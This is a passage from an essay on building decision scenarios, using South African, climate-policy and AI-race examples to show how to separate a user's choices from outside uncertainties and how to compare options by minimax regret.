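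Free play makes it hard to trace an outcome to any single choice. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) describes this problem in games where an AI system judges the players' moves. If two games receive different rulings early on, the players face different situations and make different moves, so a later difference can't be attributed to the first ruling alone. Its experiment avoided this by giving different AI judges the same 378 recorded moves, so players couldn't react to the rulings. A government that wants to know the effect of a pause faces the same difficulty. If one group of players pauses and another does not, and only the first avoids a disaster, the cause may be the pause or anything else the two groups did differently.

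### When a decision axis is sound

These cases suggest that a decision axis is sound in an exploratory set when the people using the scenarios will make the decision, the authors label the branch as a choice, and things can still go wrong after their preferred choice. Mont Fleur only partly meets these conditions.

The team presented the scenarios to the ANC, the Pan Africanist Congress and the National Party, which could settle much of the first question between them. But the list of team members identifies nobody as a National Party politician, and the Inkatha Freedom Party, an important dissenter, took no part in the exercise, an absence Kahane later called unfortunate. The team also recognised that groups such as the white right wing, trade unions and businesses withdrawing their money could each prevent the good outcome. What those groups would do was an external uncertainty for the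 negotiators.

The labelling was mostly good. The authors stated that the future depended on "the decisions and actions of the major players". The question about a settlement doesn't identify those players, but the story "Ostrich" does. The government hardens its position, the liberation movements refuse to change theirs, and the talks collapse. Readers from either side could see what their side would have to do differently.

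Mont Fleur is weaker on what can go wrong after a good choice. A settlement can still lead to "Lame Duck" or "Icarus", so the parties could not assume that signing one would be enough. But once the new government adopts sustainable policies, the only story left is "Flight of the Flamingos". That story also includes a stable region and access to world markets, which no South African government could guarantee. The team wrote no story in which the government manages its budget carefully but a world recession ruins its plans, or in which the budget balances but the poor are left behind. Some of the critics Galer cites say that the second happened, and that business-friendly policies left the poorest 40 percent of households worse off.

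The South African government's own scenarios, announced in 2003, filled one of these gaps by varying the outside world as well. As Galer describes them, they fit into a simple matrix:

| | Accommodating world | Hostile world |
|---|---|---|
| **South Africa becomes more inclusive** | Shosholoza | Dulisanang |
| **South Africa does not** | S'gudi S'nais | Skedonk |

A minister could read across the top row to see how an inclusive society might fare in good and bad conditions abroad. The minister would still have to work out which decisions lead to inclusion, because it is partly a result of policy and not simply a choice.

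An axis from "pause" to "race" could meet the conditions if the American and Chinese governments and the leading labs used the scenarios together. The scenarios might branch on whether the parties agree to slow down, whether each complies, and whether safety researchers solve the main technical problems in the extra time. *AI 2040* has a similar plot but is written mainly for American policymakers, who don't control China's choices. Even together, the governments and labs could not decide whether the research succeeds, so their scenarios would need a branch in which everyone keeps the agreement and the research still fails.

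## Ways to keep choices and uncertainties apart

For more than 25 years, climate researchers have tried to write scenarios of the coming century without assuming what governments will do about climate change. Finance ministries and port authorities may use the same scenarios for different decisions, so the researchers have had to work out which choices to leave out for which users.

### Emissions without climate policy

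In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. The terms of reference for the scenarios ruled out any new policy aimed explicitly at the climate. The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* calls these "non-intervention scenarios", and calls futures in which governments act to cut emissions "intervention scenarios". A government deciding whether to act needs to know what would happen if nobody did, and the 40 scenarios showed a range of possible outcomes.

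The boundary between choices and uncertainties was hard to draw from the start. The IPCC reviewed earlier work and found studies of sustainable development in which societies change their policies and habits so radically that emissions fall, sometimes without any climate policy. It conceded that there was "a great deal of ambiguity" about which policies count as climate policies, and it left some of these studies unclassified. A metro built to relieve traffic, for example, might also cut emissions. If a city's background scenario already includes the metro, the city can't use that scenario to test the metro as a climate policy.

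Water planners have also had trouble keeping choices and uncertainties apart. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program describes a 2005 plan for California in which one scenario continued current trends and included only the water savings that would happen "without policy initiatives". The planners included savings from revised building codes, even though revising a building code is a government decision.

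Suppose demand in the trend scenario is 100 units of water a year, which already includes savings of 15 units from the revised codes. Without the codes, demand would be 115. A legislator who proposes the same codes and subtracts their savings from 100 will expect demand of 85, because the savings have been counted twice.

### A separate layer for policy

Climate researchers later adopted a design that puts policy back in, but in a layer of its own. Kriegler, Edmonds and colleagues (2014), in *A new scenario framework for climate change research*, explain how this layer fits with two others:

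- A shared socioeconomic pathway describes how population, economies and technology might develop with no climate policy and no damage from climate change. It can include policies that governments adopt for other reasons.
- A forcing level measures how much extra energy the atmosphere traps by 2100, in watts per square metre. The four standard levels run from 2.6 to 8.5.

The pathways form the columns of a matrix, and the forcing levels form the rows. Suppose that in one pathway clean energy is cheap, and the world would emit 50 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2080 without climate policy. In another, the world relies on coal and would emit 90 billion tonnes. If a low forcing level allows 20 billion tonnes in both, policy has to remove 30 billion tonnes in the clean-energy world and 70 billion in the coal world. Researchers find the effect of policy by comparing outcomes within one column.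 Comparing 90 billion tonnes in the coal world with 20 billion in the clean-energy world would be bundling, because it would count the reduction from cheap clean energy as an effect of policy.

A row fixes the result of climate policy, and the third layer, the shared climate policy assumptions, describes how governments pursue it. This layer covers governments' goals, their measures, such as carbon taxes, and the obstacles they meet, such as countries that stay outside an agreement. The goals overlap with the rows, since a world that aims for a low forcing level and reaches it is already in the low row. Kriegler and colleagues therefore define a "reduced" version of the layer that leaves out the emissions goals, so that researchers can change the remaining policy assumptions without changing the row or column.

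With the reduced version, one team can study how the world reaches 4.5 watts through a single global carbon price, while another studies the same outcome under separate regional schemes. If their cost estimates differ, they can check whether the schemes explain the difference before they attribute it to their computer models. The main benefit of the design is that many teams can test different policies against the same background, and readers can see what each team assumed. Kriegler and colleagues add that "assumptions are not recommendations", which is useful to state next to any policy in a scenario.

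The layers are still not fully separate. Kriegler and colleagues put obstacles to climate policy that belong to a society as a whole in the socioeconomic pathway and other obstacles in the policy layer, but they list weak enforcement of land-use rules as an example of both. A government that could fix the problem, perhaps by giving people official title to their land, would want it in the policy layer. The pathways also assume no damage from climate change, which is hard to maintain in the hottest rows, where the damage might slow the growth that produced the emissions. Kriegler and colleagues accept that researchers may have to modify the pathways in such cases.

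### Where a decision to cut emissions belongs

The U.S. Climate Change Science Program's report, led by the law professor Edward Parson, keeps the user's options outside the scenarios. It includes other people's decisions as uncertainties or, if planners are confident about those decisions, as fixed assumptions.

Choices and uncertainties are fairly easy to keep apart in decisions about adapting to the effects of climate change. A port authority deciding how high to build a sea wall has almost no influence on the world's emissions, so its scenarios should include the climate policies that others are likely to adopt. It may even leave out the highest emissions if it thinks that rapid warming would alarm governments into acting.

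A national government deciding whether to cut emissions can't use scenarios that assume strict policies will keep emissions down. It may conclude from them that the danger is small and strict policies are unnecessary, which would be using the effects of a policy as an argument against adopting it.

The program calls this difficulty "reflexivity". Climate policies work by changing what drives emissions, such as how people produce energy, so a ministry can't hold its emissions scenario fixed while it tests them. The problem is greatest when the policy and the scenario cover the same geographic area. For example, a small country's carbon tax may greatly change its own emissions but hardly affects the world's.

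Decisions by other countries and by future governments are the hardest to place, because today's ministers can influence them but not control them. The program recommends treating other countries' policies as choices when officials negotiate a global strategy, and as uncertainties when they set policy at home. The same ministry may therefore need two kinds of scenario. An American government working on AI would likewise treat a joint slowdown as an option in talks with Beijing, but China's policy as an outside condition when deciding on domestic licensing.

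The program offers two ways to handle the choices of future governments. Officials can assume that they set all policy, including later policy, which lets them weigh the interests of present and future citizens together. Or they can treat later choices as uncertain, as in the earlier example of a successor who might cancel an AI pause, and ask how their own decisions would change their successors' opportunities and incentives.

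### When a baseline becomes a forecast

A scenario without climate policy describes what would follow if governments did nothing, but many readers took one such scenario as a prediction. The pathway with the highest forcing level, 8.5, became widely known as "business as usual", and researchers used it in many studies of future damage. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in *Nature* that this was misleading, because the pathway was an unlikely worst case that relied on enormous growth in coal use. Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues defended the pathway, pointing out that total emissions had so far stayed close to it.

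Part of this dispute is about facts, such as how much coal the world will burn, but part of it goes away once it is clear who will use the scenarios. The port might build its wall too high if it assumed that a world without climate policy was the most likely, since governments have already adopted some climate policies. But a government considering repealing its climate policies needs to look at a world without them, even if that world seems unlikely while the policies remain in force.

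Kriegler and colleagues mention another possible baseline, in which existing policies run until they expire and governments adopt no new ones. AI scenario writers could use the same idea. An American baseline written in December 2026 would include the current export controls and the voluntary accord that six companies signed in September, but none of the bills before Congress. It would need a clear label so that readers don't confuse it with a baseline that has no AI policy or one that includes the policies the writers expect.

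Labels can't prevent people from quoting scenarios selectively. As the U.S. Climate Change Science Program notes, supporters of strict climate policy can highlight the scenarios with the highest emissions, and opponents can highlight those with the lowest.

### Plans for each level of political will

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, separated conditions from advice in a different way. He sorted futures into four lettered levels by how hard governments and companies try to prevent an AI takeover, then asked what to do at each level. *AI 2040* later used the same letters for its plans. Marsh's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* defines the levels roughly as follows.

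| Plan | Who is willing to act | What people working on safety can do |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | The United States and China | Verify that both countries keep to an agreed slowdown |
| **B** | The US government, without a strong international deal | Use an American lead of at least a year for alignment research |
| **C** | The leading company | Use a shorter lead for alignment research |
| **D** | A handful of the leading company's employees | Get what precautions they can while the company races |

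For a safety researcher at an AI company, political will is largely an external uncertainty. The researcher can't decide whether the US and China reach a deal, but can prepare useful work for each case. For the US government, the same four plans are more like a list of options, although Plan A also needs China's consent.

The advice for Plan C illustrates the method. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises ideas by Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen for a company that is 1 to 12 months ahead of its competitors and whose leaders would slow down for several months to reduce the risk of a takeover. By default, the company should stop making its AI more capable once the AI is able to take over AI research and safety work from people, even if it isn't yet trustworthy enough to do so. The company should then use most of its lead to make the AI trustworthy.

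Greenblatt and Larsen adapt this advice to the company's conditions. A company with a large lead can stop earlier. If a company's security is so poor that Chinese progress comes mostly from stealing its models, going faster gains it little, and it might do best to match the pace at which China would advance anyway. This advice is useful because a company can find out, at least roughly, which conditions it faces.

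One of the assumptions, the willingness of the company's leaders to slow down, is external for the safety team but not for the leaders. A chief executive should treat the length of the slowdown as a choice and the size of the lead as the uncertainty. A six-month slowdown leaves the company four months ahead if its lead is ten months, but two months behind if its lead is four. Greenblatt and Larsen present the plan as a recommendation and expect companies to do something less sensible. They also think a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely result even if a company follows the plan, so they don't assume that their advice will succeed.

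*The current bottleneck is political will*, a 2026 essay by the head of the think tank CeSIA, objects that the framework treats political will as fixed when advocates could increase it. CeSIA does this kind of advocacy, and the writer tells readers to discount the argument accordingly. The essay reports that Greenblatt first put the risk of a takeover at about 45 percent under Plan D and 7 percent under Plan A, and later raised the Plan A figure to about 19 percent.

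A donor can use these estimates to compare advocacy with technical work. Suppose only Plans A and D are possible, with chances of 10 and 90 percent, and the donor can fund one of two projects. A campaign would raise the chance of Plan A to 15 percent. A research project would lower the risk under Plan D from 45 to 43 percent.

Campaign: 0.05 × (45 − 19) = 1.3 percentage points less risk

Research: 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 percentage points less risk

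The research looks better on these numbers, but with Greenblatt's earlier figure of 7 percent for Plan A, the campaign would be worth 0.05 × 38 = 1.9 points, slightly more than the research. So the essay is right that a donor should not take political will as given, but this doesn't settle how the donor should spend the money. The calculation also assumes that a future that reaches Plan A through a campaign would be as safe as one that reaches it another way, such as after a frightening accident.

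### A government with three options

Suppose a government whose companies lead the world in AI has to choose a policy towards a rival country. It can race, pause on its own, or offer to slow down under inspection if the rival does the same. If the rival refuses, the government goes back to developing AI, having lost some time but done some extra safety work.

The government faces two external uncertainties. The first is whether the rival is willing to reciprocate. A willing rival slows down if the government does and races if the government races, while an unwilling rival carries on at its own pace. The second is whether alignment is hard or easy, which nobody chooses. The table gives each option an invented score out of 100 in each of the four possible states.

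| | Willing rival, hard alignment | Willing rival, easy alignment | Unwilling rival, hard alignment | Unwilling rival, easy alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Race** | 10 | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| **Unilateral pause** | 50 | 50 | 25 | 30 |
| **Conditional offer** | 80 | 65 | 20 | 60 |

The scores compare options within a column. The offer gets 80 when alignment is hard and 65 when it is easy, which means that a deal improves greatly on racing in the first case and only slightly in the second, not that the government should hope for hard alignment. A gap of ten points should stand for an equally serious loss in every column.

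No option is best in every scenario. The offer does best if the rival is willing. If the rival is unwilling, the pause does best when alignment is hard, because at least one country is not cutting corners, and racing does best when alignment is easy, because the government wins with a safe system.

One way to choose is to look at regret, which is the gap between an option's score in a state and the best score that any option gets in that state. In the notation used for the oil company, where m is the result of option l under conditions x:

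regret(l, x) = (highest m under x) − m(l, x)

If the rival is willing and alignment is hard, the best score is 80, so racing has a regret of 80 − 10 = 70. The other regrets follow in the same way.

| | Willing, hard | Willing, easy | Unwilling, hard | Unwilling, easy | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Race** | 70 | 5 | 15 | 0 | **70** |
| **Unilateral pause** | 30 | 15 | 0 | 40 | **40** |
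| **Conditional offer** | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 | **10** |

A government that wants to limit how badly it could choose will pick the option whose largest regret is smallest, a rule known as minimax regret. Here it makes the offer, which is never more than 10 points worse than the best option.

A sceptic might reply that an unwilling rival would drag out the talks and use the time to catch up. Suppose the offer's last two scores therefore fall from 20 and 60 to 5 and 25. If the rival is unwilling and alignment is easy, the offer's regret is now 70 − 25 = 45. The pause's largest regret is still 40, so the pause wins.

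Somebody else might accept the sceptic's scores but think racing is less dangerous than the table suggests, perhaps because companies would fix the worst problems as they arose. Suppose this person raises racing's two scores under hard alignment from 10 to 45. With a willing rival and hard alignment, racing's regret falls from 70 to 80 − 45 = 35. Racing also becomes the best option when the rival is unwilling and alignment is hard. This increases the regret of the other two options in that case, but not enough to change their largest regrets.

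| Largest regret | Race | Pause | Offer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original scores** | 70 | 40 | 10 | Offer |
| **A failed offer costs more** | 70 | 40 | 45 | Pause |
| **A failed offer costs more, and racing is safer** | 35 | 40 | 45 | Race |

Each option has now come out ahead using the same rows and columns. The layout gives no option an advantage, so anyone who dislikes the result has to dispute particular scores.

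Finding out which scores matter is also easy. The sceptic lowered two of them, but only the last one changed the winner. The pause beats the offer if the offer scores below 30 when the rival is unwilling and alignment is easy. The government and the sceptic could therefore stop arguing about the offer in general and look for evidence on how much ground the government would lose if talks failed.

### Whether to use regret at all

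Minimax regret needs no probabilities, which helps when advisers can't agree on any. But it can pick an option that looks poor to someone who does have them. Take the sceptic's scores, and suppose that alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. The average scores are then:

| | Willing rival | Unwilling rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Race** | 35 | 40 |
| **Unilateral pause** | 50 | 27.5 |
| **Conditional offer** | 72.5 | 15 |

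The offer has the highest average if the rival is more than 40 percent likely to be willing, and racing does if the chance is lower. The pause never has the highest average, but it does best on regret because it avoids the largest mistakes. A government with good intelligence about its rival might not need that protection.

Regret also depends on which options are listed. If a law ruled out racing, the best available score against an unwilling rival with easy alignment would fall from 70 to 30. On the sceptic's scores, the pause's largest regret would drop from 40 to 30 and the offer's from 45 to 20, so the offer would beat the pause even though neither option's scores had changed. Authors could exploit this by adding an option that nobody would choose, so it is worth checking whether the same option still wins without the unrealistic ones.

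### Looking for the conditions that break a plan

Researchers associated with RAND developed robust decision making for cases where experts can't agree on how likely various futures are, or even on how actions lead to results. Usually, experts estimate those probabilities first, and the decision-maker then picks the best option. In robust decision making, analysts start with an option and search for the conditions in which it fails. A robust option does reasonably well across a wide range of conditions, though analysts measure this in several ways, including regret.

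The method builds on the separation of levers from external uncertainties in RAND's study of the next hundred years. Analysts typically run a computer model of an option thousands of times, with different outside conditions each time, and record the conditions in which the option does badly. They then use statistical software to look for what those failures have in common. The result is a short description, such as "the plan fails when growth is fast and clean technology stays expensive", which can serve as a scenario. Its axes come from the weaknesses of a particular option rather than workshop participants' general sense of what is important, so they are more likely to matter to the decision. Finally, the analysts change the option to deal with the weakness and test it again.

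The government's table is small enough to do this by hand. On the sceptic's scores, the offer fails when the rival is unwilling, because talks drag on. The government could add a three-month deadline, after which it resumes development. Suppose the deadline makes a good agreement slightly harder to reach but limits the delay, so that the new option scores 70, 60, 15 and 55 across the four states. Its regrets are then 10, 5, 10 and 15. The largest is 15, compared with 40 for the pause and 45 for the offer without a deadline, so looking for where the offer fails has produced a better option than any on the original list.

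Marsh reasons similarly without a model. Many AI policies could help or harm depending on what happens later, so Marsh looks for early steps that would do some good under all four of Greenblatt's plans. One is a registry of where advanced AI chips are and who owns them. Another is equipment that would let a data centre keep running existing AI models while preventing it from training new ones. Both would make an agreement with China easier to verify, and Marsh thinks they would do little damage if no agreement were reached. A company that expected to be regulated through the registry might disagree, and could challenge that specific claim.

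### Options that change the conditions

The government's choice may affect whether the rival is willing to make a deal, contrary to the assumption in the government's table. Marsh discusses policies that would improve America's position if there were no deal, such as giving the federal government the power to combine companies' computing resources. A stronger America might persuade a reluctant China to negotiate by making the race less attractive to it. But if China already wanted a deal, a stronger America might lose interest in one, and preparations for a race could also increase mistrust. Marsh is therefore unsure whether export controls do more good or harm.

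Planners can deal with some of this by describing the rival more precisely. Suppose the government can make its offer straight away or build up its computing power first. A rival could accept in both cases, only after the build-up, only without it, or in neither case. Like the companies' willingness to obey a pause, each of these patterns holds whichever option the government chooses. Combining the four patterns with hard or easy alignment gives eight states instead of four. The number grows quickly, since a rival with two possible responses to each of five options has 2⁵, or 32, patterns of response. Planners will usually have to keep only the patterns that change which option is best. Role-play exercises might help them find patterns they had missed.

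### Disputed scores and several decision-makers

Experts may disagree about a score because they expect different results or care about different things. Two advisers might agree that a unilateral pause would let a rival that refuses to pause take the lead safely. One gives this result 30 because people survive and prosper, while the other gives it 5 because an authoritarian state would dominate the world. More evidence about AI won't resolve their disagreement. They should publish separate tables, or at least explain what their scores measure, so that readers can see whether the disagreement changes which option is best.

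If the head of government controls the offer and the legislature controls the money for inspectors, each needs a table that treats the other's choice as an uncertainty. The rival could also draw up a table, with this government's policy as an uncertainty. If both sides negotiate, they may do better to work out the possible agreements together, as the climate officials do when they discuss a global strategy.

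Published scenarios have even more users. Parson (2008) argues in *Useful global-change scenarios* that scenario producers can't consult them all, and that consulting only the few who are available would bias the scenarios towards those users' interests. Some users need emissions scenarios without new policy, others need them with whatever policy is likely, and others want to start from a target. Parson proposes that producers publish their reasoning and assumptions, including any probability judgements they can make, in enough detail for users to change them. Climate scenario teams had often declined to give probabilities, describing their scenarios only as "all plausible" or "equally sound".

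AI scenario teams could do the same with little extra work, using a table of assumptions that lists each government's and company's decisions on separate lines. A Chinese official or a small state's defence ministry could then reclassify the variables for their own use.

### A checklist for reading or building a set

If readers can't answer the first question below from a published scenario set, they can still choose a user, such as their own government, and apply the remaining questions.

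1. Who is the user, what do they have to decide, and by when?
2. For each axis, will the user learn the answer or decide it? Anything the user decides belongs in the list of options.
3. If somebody else decides it, who? If the user could influence them, the scenario should describe how they would respond to each option.
4. Does an axis describe a result, such as "AI is safe"? If so, what causes the result, and who controls each cause?
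5. Which policies does the background already include, including any adopted for other reasons? Is it a world with no policy, existing policy or expected policy?
6. Can the user try every option in every scenario, and does the authors' favourite do badly in at least one?
7. Do any probabilities cover outside conditions only, leaving out the user's own choice?
8. Which score or assumption would have to change for a different option to win, and what evidence is there for it?
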